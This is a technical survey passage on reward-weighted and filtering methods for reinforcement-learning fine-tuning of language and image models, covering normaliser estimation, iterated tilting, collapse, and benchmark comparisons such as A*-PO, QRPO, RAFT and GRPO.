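For weighted likelihood, the direct remedy is to draw several responses to each prompt and divide their weights by their sum. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, do this for robot control. Their algorithm, MPO, samples several actions a_i in each state s, scores them with a learned function Q that predicts returns, and gives each one the weight

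w_i = exp(Q(s,a_i)/η) / Σ_j exp(Q(s,a_j)/η)

The policy then trains on these actions by weighted maximum likelihood. MPO sets the temperature η, which corresponds to β, by minimising ηε plus the average of η log Z(s) over states, where ε is the allowed KL divergence. The user therefore chooses ε, which doesn't depend on the scale of the reward.

MPO is close to REPS, but it reweights only the actions within each state, not the distribution of states. Because Q can score an action without executing it, MPO can easily sample many actions per state. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say this greatly reduces the variance of the estimate.

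In a language model, the reward takes the place of Q. Each prompt's weights sum to 1, so all prompts count equally. But the method has the finite-sample bias of soft best-of-n. With four responses to prompt B, the model learns to imitate a success rate of 25% instead of 45%. If all four responses are wrong, they still share the full weight of 1, and the model learns to imitate them. With one response per prompt, the method is ordinary fine-tuning.

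*Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) implements AWAC with a similar-looking formula that divides each weight by the sum of the weights over a minibatch that mixes many states. As in RWR, the shared denominator leaves the relative weights unchanged, so with weights of exp(r/β), prompt A still has about 3.7 times the weight of prompt B.

*V-MPO* (2019) also weights state-action pairs jointly, but it uses only the half of each batch with the highest advantages, which substantially improved learning. Dropping the other half can unbalance prompts further. If prompts A and B have 100 responses each and each prompt's mean reward is its baseline, the top half contains 80 responses to A and 20 to B. At β = 0.5, A then has 1.7 times the weight of B, compared with 0.92 times when all responses are kept.

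Minibatch normalisation also introduces bias and variance. Cetin and colleagues tested whether these explained why AWAC did worse on simulated robots when data from other tasks was added to its stored training data. The added data lowered AWAC's total score over four environments, each scored up to about 100 points, from 355.5 to 276.4. Their alternative, ASAC, draws state-action pairs from the whole dataset with probability proportional to their exponential weights, then trains on them without weights.

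ASAC did no better. With larger networks and five return predictors, it scored 356 or 365, depending on the architecture, while AWAC scored 367 with either architecture. Larger networks alone had brought AWAC back to 355.9. The test provides little evidence about a separate normaliser for each state, because both methods give a state the same expected total weight. To give prompts equal weight, the sampler would have to choose a prompt uniformly and then a response within it, which is soft best-of-n. But the benefit of larger networks fits the theory, since unequal weights matter less when a model can fit every state.

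### Estimating the soft value before training

For regression, the trainer needs log Z(x) itself. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate it before training starts. Their method, A*-PO, has two stages:

1. Draw N responses to each training prompt from the reference policy and compute V̂(x) = β₁ log[(1/N) Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)/β₁)].
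2. Repeatedly draw one response per prompt from the current model and take a few gradient steps on the squared difference between β₂ log(π_θ/π_ref) and r − V̂(x).

The first stage requires no gradients and runs in parallel. The second needs neither a value network nor several responses per prompt.

The estimate is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. With eight responses and β₁ = 0.5, it averages 0.899 on prompt A, where the true value is 0.905, and 0.207 on prompt B, where the true value is 0.247. There is a 43% chance that all eight responses to B fail, which makes the estimate zero.

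Brantley and colleagues prove that if every prompt has a success rate of at least some v > 0, the loss in reward from this error is at most of order [min(e^{1/β} − 1, 1/v)² / N]^{1/4}, ignoring other factors. At β = 0.1 the first term in the minimum is about 22,000, but with v = 0.1 the second is only 10. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many responses.

The experiments used N = 8, β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.001. At β = 0.001 the true soft value of prompt B is 0.998, so the first-stage estimate of about 0.2 is far from the normaliser of the second-stage target. This error would be serious with stored responses, but in A*-PO the responses come from the current model, so V̂ acts mainly as a baseline that reduces noise.

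The baseline still affected the results. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose with N and began to level off at eight responses. Accuracy also rose as β₁ fell from infinity, where V̂ is the mean reward, towards 1/8. One possible reason is that the best baseline tracks the model's current success rate, which rises during training. A fixed value somewhat above the starting rate would then be a reasonable compromise.

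The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on competition problems from MATH. REBEL avoids the normaliser by regressing on reward differences between two responses. GRPO used two responses per prompt.

| Method | Accuracy on MATH500 | Training time (hours) | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.4% | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2% | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6% | 14.7 | 0.124 |
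| A*-PO | 76.2% | 11.0 | 0.078 |

A*-PO also saved time in the smaller models, but its accuracy there was about the same as that of the other methods. Dropping the prompts on which all eight first-stage responses failed saved another 28% of training time, with no loss of accuracy. The same filter would remove 43% of prompts like B, even though the model can sometimes solve them.

### Learning the soft value

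Many datasets contain one scored response per prompt, such as a chat reply with a thumbs up or down, and no reference samples from which to estimate Z(x). Richemond and colleagues train a second network to predict the soft value. Their method, DRO, minimises

½ E[(r(x,y) − V(x) − β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²]

over both the policy and V. They prove that the only solution is the tilted target together with V = V*, provided that the data can contain every response the reference policy can produce. The optimum has zero loss, which forces π_θ to equal π_ref exp((r − V)/β). Those probabilities sum to 1 only if V is the soft value.

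The proof assumes unlimited data. With one response per prompt, the training loss is also zero if the value network memorises each reward and the policy never changes. DRO can therefore learn from such data only if the value network generalises between prompts. AWR similarly depends on shared parameters in this situation.

Richemond and colleagues also work out what happens if V is wrong and stays fixed. Let μ be the policy that produced the data, and V^π the offset that best fits the data for a given policy. The trained policy π then behaves as if each reward were

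r(x,y) − [π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] · (V^π(x) − V(x))

When V is too low, this subtracts most from the responses whose probability has grown most relative to the data.

The DRO paper compares DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, a set of scored chat responses, using T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. KTO learns from responses labelled good or bad and, according to the paper, assumes the same normaliser for every prompt in a batch. With PaLM 2, another language model, as the judge, DRO's responses beat KTO's 63.4% of the time with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger one. Some prompts in this dataset may have several responses, so the experiment is not a strict test of the one-response case.

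An ablation with the smaller model is more informative about the normaliser. After 10,000 training steps, DRO beat the original model 76.6% of the time with separate values and 72.1% with a single value for the whole batch. When the policy network also predicted the values, the win rates fell to 55.5% and 57.6%.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, nevertheless store the offset in the policy network. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, and adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logits for the first token of the response therefore contain one spare number per prompt, v_θ(x), the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. Their loss is equivalent to

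(log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + v_θ(x) − r(x,y)/β)²

which is DRO's loss divided by β²/2, with v_θ(x) in the role of log Z(x). The method, TBRM, needs no second network and one response per prompt. On six mathematical benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9% with TBRM and 41.9% with PPO when each used one response per prompt. With four responses, TBRM averaged 45.4% and GRPO 44.1%. These runs generated new responses at every step, so they don't show how well the logits would learn the offset from stored data.

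### Using the mean reward as the offset

The simplest stand-in for the soft value is the mean reward of the prompt's sampled responses. According to *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, the developers of the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 trained them this way. At each round, the current model π_t generates a batch of responses, and the trainer minimises

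½ E_{y∼π_t}[(log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − (r(x,y) − m(x))/β)²]

where m(x) is the mean reward. In this method π_t takes the place of the reference policy and changes from round to round.

The mean reward is never above the soft value, so this offset errs on the low side. The paper derives the exact solution. Writing ρ for the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, the solution satisfies

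log ρ + (λ/β²) ρ = (r − m)/β

where the constant λ ≥ 0 makes the probabilities sum to 1. An exponential tilt would have a constant in place of the second term. Here the term grows with ρ, so it holds back large increases in probability. The same policy maximises

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_t) − (λ/2β) χ²(π ‖ π_t)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (ρ − 1)² over the old policy's responses. Replacing log Z(x) by the mean therefore adds a second penalty, and its strength adapts to the prompt.

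For pass/fail rewards, let p be the old success rate and s the new one. As β shrinks, λ/β approaches p(1 − p) and the extra penalty approaches (s − p)²/2. When s is close to 1, a small gain in success rate raises the penalty by (1 − p) times the gain, so the net benefit is only p times the gain. The probability of an incorrect response is therefore multiplied by about exp(−p/β), whereas the exact tilt would multiply it by about exp(−1/β)/p.

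The method therefore raises the success rate on hard prompts less than an exact update would. At β = 0.1, one exact update would raise the success rate on prompt B from 0.1 to 0.9996, but the mean-reward update raises it to 0.746. On prompt A, both updates give a success rate above 0.999.

### When the biased offset works better

A direct estimate of log Z(x) has less bias than the mean reward but can be noisier. The next table gives the root-mean-square error of each as an estimate of the soft value, for the example at β = 0.5.

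| Estimate | A, 8 responses | B, 8 responses | B, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.176 | 0.181 | 0.165 |
| β log of the average exponentiated reward | 0.080 | 0.201 | 0.146 |

On prompt B, the mean is the better estimate with eight responses but the worse one with 16. According to the paper, the direct estimate becomes reliable above a threshold of order 1/p responses, the number needed to expect at least one success.

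At a low temperature, the noise can do more harm than these errors suggest. Suppose a prompt has a 1% success rate, 16 responses and β = 0.05, and the normaliser for one incorrect response is estimated from the other 15. In 86% of batches, the other 15 are all wrong, and both methods leave the response's probability unchanged. If exactly one of them is correct, the direct estimate of log Z jumps from 0 to 17.3, and the resulting target makes the incorrect response about 30 million times less likely. The mean reward rises from 0 to 1/15, and using it instead gives a target that makes the incorrect response about four times less likely.

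The bias of the mean makes updates smaller, and the next round can continue from where they stopped. The error in a direct estimate of Z(x) varies from batch to batch, and the model may fit it. The mean is therefore the better choice when successes are rare, β is small and training has several rounds. There is more reason to estimate Z(x) when each prompt has many responses and training has a single round.

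The experiments used 16 responses per prompt on mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, regression on the estimated log Z(x) was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger β, while regression on the mean stayed stable. The next table gives average percentage accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, with ranges covering different values of β. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies its correction for outdated samples to whole responses instead of single tokens.

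| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Policy gradient with fresh responses at every step | 18.5 | not tested |
| Regression with the mean reward | 17.6–19.6 | 42.6–44.0 |

The mean-reward method therefore matched the best alternative on both models without clearly beating it. Its main advantage over the policy gradient was that it trained 4.6 times faster per token. It generated responses in batches 16 times as large, which made generation more efficient, and divided each batch among 16 updates.

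### Quantile rewards with a known constant

All these methods approximate the normaliser of the original reward. Matrenok and colleagues instead change the reward so that the normaliser is known exactly. Their method, QRPO, replaces r with the quantile reward u. The target is then the same tilt on u that Gui and colleagues compared with best-of-n, and when rewards have no ties its normaliser is

Z = β(e^{1/β} − 1)

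on every prompt. The loss is the usual regression with u as the reward and β log Z as the offset:

E[(u(x,y) − β log(β(e^{1/β} − 1)) − β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²]

At β = 0.1 the offset is 0.770. The trainer can also reshape the reward with a function f(u), and Z is then the integral of exp(f(u)/β) over u from 0 to 1. Choosing f(u) = log u gives the best-of-n target, but in preliminary experiments it worked slightly worse than f(u) = u.

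QRPO still has to estimate u, using the fraction of n reference rewards that are no higher than the response's own. This estimate is much more reliable than an estimate of Z(x). Its standard error is at most 0.5/√n, or 0.11 for 20 reference responses, and it is unbiased when no rewards are tied. In a squared loss, unbiased noise in the target does not change the best fit on average.

Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. Using more helped when the training responses came from the reference policy, but made little difference when they came from a stronger model. Most responses from a stronger model score higher than nearly all the reference responses, so their quantiles are close to 1 however many reference responses are used. QRPO then trains the model to multiply the probability of nearly all the training responses by the same factor, about 1/β, and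 the reward adds little information.

They trained 225 models with each of four methods and chose the best using validation data. The baselines were DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for response length. The next table gives results in per cent. The first four columns are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, adjusted for length. The last is the average pass rate on LeetCode programming problems, where the training reward was the share of test cases the code passed.

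| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO was best or tied for best in every column, though its lead over SimPO with Mistral was negligible. On LeetCode, supervised training on correct solutions lowered the pass rate from 20.9% to 18.8%, while QRPO raised it to 32.7%. For Magpie-Air, whose responses come from a stronger model, the chosen QRPO models used a single reference response per prompt, so their results provide little evidence about accurate quantiles. The study left out DRO, so it doesn't show whether a known constant works better than a learned one.

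Pass/fail rewards break the assumption behind the formula. Every correct response has a quantile of 1, and every incorrect one has a quantile of 1 − p, which is 0.2 on prompt A and 0.9 on prompt B. At β = 0.5, the true normaliser is about 6.2 on both prompts, while the formula gives 3.2. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version for rewards with few possible values, which computes the average directly. This corrects the constant, but the rewards for correct and incorrect responses on prompt B still differ by only 0.1. The resulting target raises the success rate from 0.8 to 0.95 on prompt A, but only from 0.1 to 0.12 on prompt B, so the model would learn almost nothing from prompt B, where it has the most room to improve.

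## What repeated rounds of filtering or weighting converge to

Most of the analysis so far describes a single round, in which all the responses come from one fixed reference policy. Developers often repeat the process by sampling from the newly trained model, filtering or weighting the new responses, and training again. Each round tilts the previous model's output distribution, so the target changes every round, even for a loss with the correct normaliser.

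### How the tilt accumulates

Suppose that every round fits its target exactly. The first round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds the policy is

π_k(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(k r(x,y)/β) / Z_k(x)

where Z_k(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Running k rounds at temperature β is therefore the same as running one round at β/k. The next table follows the two example prompts at β = 0.5. Its last two columns give the reward minus the KL penalty, with the penalty measured from the original reference policy.

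| Rounds | Success rate, A | Success rate, B | Objective, A | Objective, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.967 | 0.451 | 0.905 | 0.247 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.858 | 0.895 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.890 | −0.097 |

One round reaches the optimum on both prompts, and further rounds move away from it. Under the original objective, prompt B scores lower after two rounds than with no training. Prompt A loses little because its KL divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. Using a temperature of kβ in each of k rounds reaches the optimum for β.

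The effect of best-of-n accumulates faster over repeated rounds. After one exact round, a single draw from the model has the same distribution as the best of n draws from the reference policy. The best of n draws from this model therefore has the same distribution as the best of n² reference draws, and k exact rounds give best-of-n^k. If rewards have no ties, the density relative to the original reference policy is n^k u^(n^k − 1), where u is the reward's quantile under that policy. Three rounds of best-of-4 are thus equivalent to best-of-64, but take 12 draws per prompt instead of 64. J-BOND uses a moving anchor to reduce the number of draws in this way.

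If the weight is the reward itself, which must then be positive, k rounds give a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) r(x,y)^k. Adding a constant to every reward changes how quickly the policy shifts toward better responses. Each round doubles the odds of the better of two responses if their rewards are 1 and 2, but raises them by only 9% if the rewards are 11 and 12.

A pass/fail filter that keeps every correct response reaches its limit in one round if the model fits the filtered distribution exactly. The filter's weights are 0 and 1, which stay the same when raised to any power, so conditioning on success a second time changes nothing. If the fit is imperfect, later rounds can still correct it.

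### The convergence theorem for reward-weighted regression

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, study repeated weighting by raw returns in problems with many steps. Let Q_k(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy π_k, and let V_k(s) be its average over the actions of π_k. They show that one exact round gives

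π_{k+1}(a|s) = π_k(a|s) Q_k(s,a) / V_k(s)

For prompts and responses, Q_k is the reward, which gives the r^k formula. If the rewards for a prompt have mean m and variance σ² under the current policy, one round raises the mean to m + σ²/m. The policy therefore keeps improving until all the responses it still produces have the same reward. Štrupl and colleagues prove the corresponding result for problems with many steps and show that the values converge to those of an optimal policy.

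The theorem assumes that the state and action spaces are compact, rewards and transitions vary continuously, and all rewards are positive. The starting policy must give every action a positive density that varies continuously. The update must also be exact, with known expected returns and a policy that can fit every state separately. The error shrinks at least geometrically if there are finitely many states and actions, but it can shrink more slowly with continuous actions.

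A language model doesn't satisfy the exactness condition because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. Štrupl and colleagues note that the fitting error in each state would then be weighted in proportion to how often the policy visits that state and to the state's value, which is the prompt-weight problem again.

Exponential weights also fall outside the theorem. Štrupl and colleagues show that a nonlinear transformation of the reward can change which policy is optimal, contrary to an earlier claim by Peters and Schaal. Suppose one action always returns 1 and another returns 0 or 1.8 with equal probability. The first action has the higher average reward, but at β = 0.5 its average exponential weight is 7.4, compared with 18.8 for the second, so repeated exponential weighting would converge on the second action.

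The "global optimum" in the theorem is the highest expected reward with no KL penalty. When the reward model is learned, the KL penalty is meant to prevent this outcome.

### Collapse in image generation

Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, derive the same accumulation for flow-matching models, which generate images by moving random noise along a learned velocity field. After N exact rounds of weighting the training loss by exp(τr), where τ corresponds to 1/β, the model's distribution is proportional to the original one times exp(Nτr). If a single image has the highest reward, the distribution converges to that image alone.

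Small differences in reward are enough to cause collapse. In one experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a model of handwritten digits to produce even numbers, using a classifier's confidence as the reward and τ = 10. Two equally legible digits might differ in reward by 0.01. After 50 exact rounds, that difference would multiply the odds of one over the other by e⁵ ≈ 150. The model did collapse when trained without a penalty.

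Stable Diffusion 3, a large text-to-image model, showed similar behaviour. Without a penalty, the paper's method and two filtering methods each produced nearly identical images for a given prompt, although the rewards were high. This evidence is a visual comparison on a few prompts, but it matches the theory.

### Keeping the target in place

The simplest remedy is to keep sampling from the original reference policy, so that the target stays fixed and later rounds only add data. The disadvantage is that hard prompts need more samples for each correct response. On prompt B, 100 samples from the reference policy yield 10 correct responses, while 100 from the model after one round would yield 45.

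STaR, an early self-training method for reasoning, retrains the original pre-trained model in each round, as *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out, but its training responses come from the latest model. If the fit is exact, only the source of the responses matters, so the tilt accumulates even though each round restarts from the original weights.

Importance correction, which multiplies each weight by π_ref(y|x)/π_k(y|x), allows sampling from the latest model without changing the target. After one exact round on prompt B, a correct response has a corrected weight of 7.39 × 0.1/0.451 = 1.64, and an incorrect one has 0.9/0.549 = 1.64. All the weights for a prompt equal Z(x), so further training does not change the policy. However, the corrected weights are noisy. If the two policies differ by 1% on each of 1,000 tokens, always in the same direction,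 the ratio for the whole response differs from 1 by a factor of about 21,000.

A penalty towards a fixed anchor limits the tilt instead of cancelling it. Suppose each round maximises

average reward − β₁ KL(π ‖ π_k) − β₀ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

If π_k is proportional to π_ref exp(t_k r), the solution has the same form, with

t_{k+1} = (β₁ t_k + 1) / (β₀ + β₁)

The value of t converges to 1/β₀, so the policy approaches the tilted target for β₀, whatever the value of β₁. When β₀ and β₁ are both 0.5, the success rate on prompt B is 0.232, 0.332 and 0.390 after the first three rounds and approaches 0.451. Without the fixed anchor, β₀ is zero and t grows by 1/β₁ per round without limit.

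Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, combine a moving reference with a fixed anchor for image models. They cancel the normaliser by subtracting a weighted average of the rewards within each prompt. They measure probability ratios against a reference that follows the model during training, but argue that following too closely allows gradual drift and encourages the model to exploit flaws in the reward. To counter this, they penalise KL divergence from the original pre-trained model, with a strength that adapts to the reward. They also generate samples with a separate model, because the training signal vanishes when the reference is too close to the model being trained.

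Calculating KL divergence for flow-matching models takes a lot of compute, so Fan and colleagues penalise the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They bound it by the squared difference between the current and original velocity fields, which is easy to estimate. The penalty preserved variety in their experiments, and it also prevented collapse when added to the two filtering methods on Stable Diffusion 3. A stronger penalty kept the model closer to the original and lowered the final reward.

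### Iterated filtering against policy gradients

RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) is the usual name for iterated filtering of language-model responses. Xiong and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In each iteration of RAFT, the current model generated four responses to each of 1,024 prompts and was then trained on the highest-scoring ones, normally the correct ones.

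Their variant RAFT++ adds the ratio of the current model's token probabilities to those of the model that generated the batch, clipped as in PPO. This corrects for changes in the model during an iteration but doesn't restore the original reference policy, so it differs from the importance correction described above. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on three mathematical benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem.

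| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO and learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations. By then its entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are, had fallen much more quickly than GRPO's. Raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 kept the entropy steadier and improved the later results. Xiong and colleagues conclude that incorrect responses help maintain exploration.

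Experiments on smaller models are less favourable to filtering. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models on 1,800 school mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. One version of GRPO ignored every response that scored below its group's average and left the rest of the loss unchanged. The table gives average accuracy on five English-language mathematical benchmarks.

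| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| GRPO, above-average responses only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| GRPO without clipping or probability ratios | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |

(The paper gives 13.4 for the original Llama model, but the five scores it lists average 17.2.)

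On the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, both methods without negative examples collapsed within 20 steps into very short outputs. On the other two models, removing the negative examples from GRPO lowered performance by only 1.6 and 0.3 points. Carrino and colleagues call negative feedback indispensable, which fits the results only for the smallest model.

### Accumulated tilt or missing negative examples

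*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes RAFT-type algorithms as a variant of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0. Changing the reward for incorrect responses from 0 to −1 doubles the expected gradient for a prompt but doesn't change its direction. To see this, let g₊ and g₋ be the averages of ∇log π_θ over the model's correct and incorrect responses to a prompt, and let p be the model's success rate on that prompt. Since ∇log π_θ averages to zero over all the model's responses, p g₊ + (1−p) g₋ = 0. The expected gradient is p g₊ with rewards of 1 and 0, and p g₊ − (1−p) g₋ = 2p g₊ with rewards of +1 and −1.

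With fresh samples and a single small step, negative examples therefore change the noise in a prompt's update but not its expected direction. If the model always solves a prompt, GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero, so the prompt contributes no update. RAFT still trains on whichever correct responses it drew. Its expected gradient is zero, but random changes accumulate, and a solution method that disappears from the samples can't easily return.

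Suppose two methods are equally common at first, each round keeps 10 responses, and the model exactly reproduces the proportions of the two methods among those responses. The probability that two responses use different methods falls by 10% per round on average, from 0.50 to 0.17 after ten rounds. This loss of diversity happens even without a tilt or any difference in reward.

The comparison between RAFT++ and GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of negative examples, because GRPO also skips prompts that the model has fully solved. Xiong and colleagues found that removing both fully solved and fully failed prompts from REINFORCE gave accuracy similar to GRPO's and better-behaved entropy. Most of the gain in reward came from removing the failed prompts. Running RAFT++ without the solved prompts would help show whether its entropy falls because it trains on those prompts or because it lacks negative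 examples.

Solved prompts can't explain the collapse of the above-average-only version of GRPO, which gives them no weight either. Response length may matter more there. The loss divides each response's contribution by its token count, so short successful responses get a larger push per token. Without negative examples, the loss doesn't push short failures down in the same way. The reward also included 0.1 points for correct formatting, so in a group with no correct answer, a short, well-formatted wrong answer could count as a success.

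The tilt can still accumulate with pass/fail rewards if the model can't tell which problems need which method. Suppose a common method solves 90% of the problems of some type, a rare one solves the other 10%, and the model initially uses them 90% and 10% of the time. Filtering multiplies the odds of the common method by 9 each round, so the share of the rare method falls from 10% to 1.2% and then to 0.14%. The overall success rate rises from 82% towards 90%, but the model almost never solves the problems that need the rare method.

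Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, prove a general version of this result. They model reasoning as a path through a tree of states, in which common steps lead to solutions that work on most instances of a task. Without a KL penalty, RAFT, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO all eventually drive the probability of every rare correct path below any given threshold, so negative examples do not prevent this loss. Adding a KL penalty or leaving out easy instances helps preserve the rare paths. Bu and colleagues caution that their simple model may not apply directly to large language models.

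### Responses the sampler never produces

Reweighting can't give probability to a response that had none. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost every text, so in practice the limit is that weights can't directly reinforce a solution missing from the samples. Training on other responses may raise that solution's probability through shared parameters, but this isn't guaranteed.

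Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured how reinforcement learning with checkable rewards changes the set of problems a model can solve at all. They sampled up to 16,384 responses per question, depending on the benchmark, from models before and after training, and counted a question as solved if at least one response passed. If 8,192 responses to a question all fail, the model's success rate on it is below 0.037% with 95% confidence, but may still be above zero.

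| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |

All eight models in the study lost more questions than they gained. The original models had already solved most of the questions, so there was more to lose. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 6.8% of the questions its original model could solve and gained 5.7% of those it couldn't. Lucky guesses may also favour the original models, whose answers are more varied. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so thousands of different attempts can include the right one by chance.

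Wu and colleagues prove that an exact pass/fail tilt preserves the mix of correct responses and can never lower pass@k, so the tilt on each question doesn't cause the losses. Shared parameters and finite samples, which the exact theory leaves out, could both cause them. These models were all trained with reinforcement learning, so the results also show that methods using negative examples can lose solutions.

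A model can lose more questions as training continues. In a run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had gained 13 OlympiadBench questions and lost 22 after 30 steps. After 300 steps it had gained 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%.

Entropy can be a misleading measure of this change. On five mathematical benchmarks, ProRL training raised average accuracy from 54.5% to 65.4%. The entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, while the average entropy of individual tokens rose from 0.44 to 0.52. A model can therefore vary its wording more while its answers become more uniform. Lower answer entropy is not necessarily harmful. If a problem has only one correct answer, a model that always gives it has an answer entropy of zero.

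Some gains were large. On a graph-colouring task, the original model's success rate was 0% with one attempt and 90% with 4,096, while the ProRL model's was 88% with one attempt. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may help a model combine steps it could already perform separately, or present its answers in the required format.

They also compared DAPO with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, using the same 7-billion-parameter model and dataset. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and supervised fine-tuning scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning reached 66.9%, the original model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. A likely reason is that supervised training can use solutions that the model would rarely or never have written itself.
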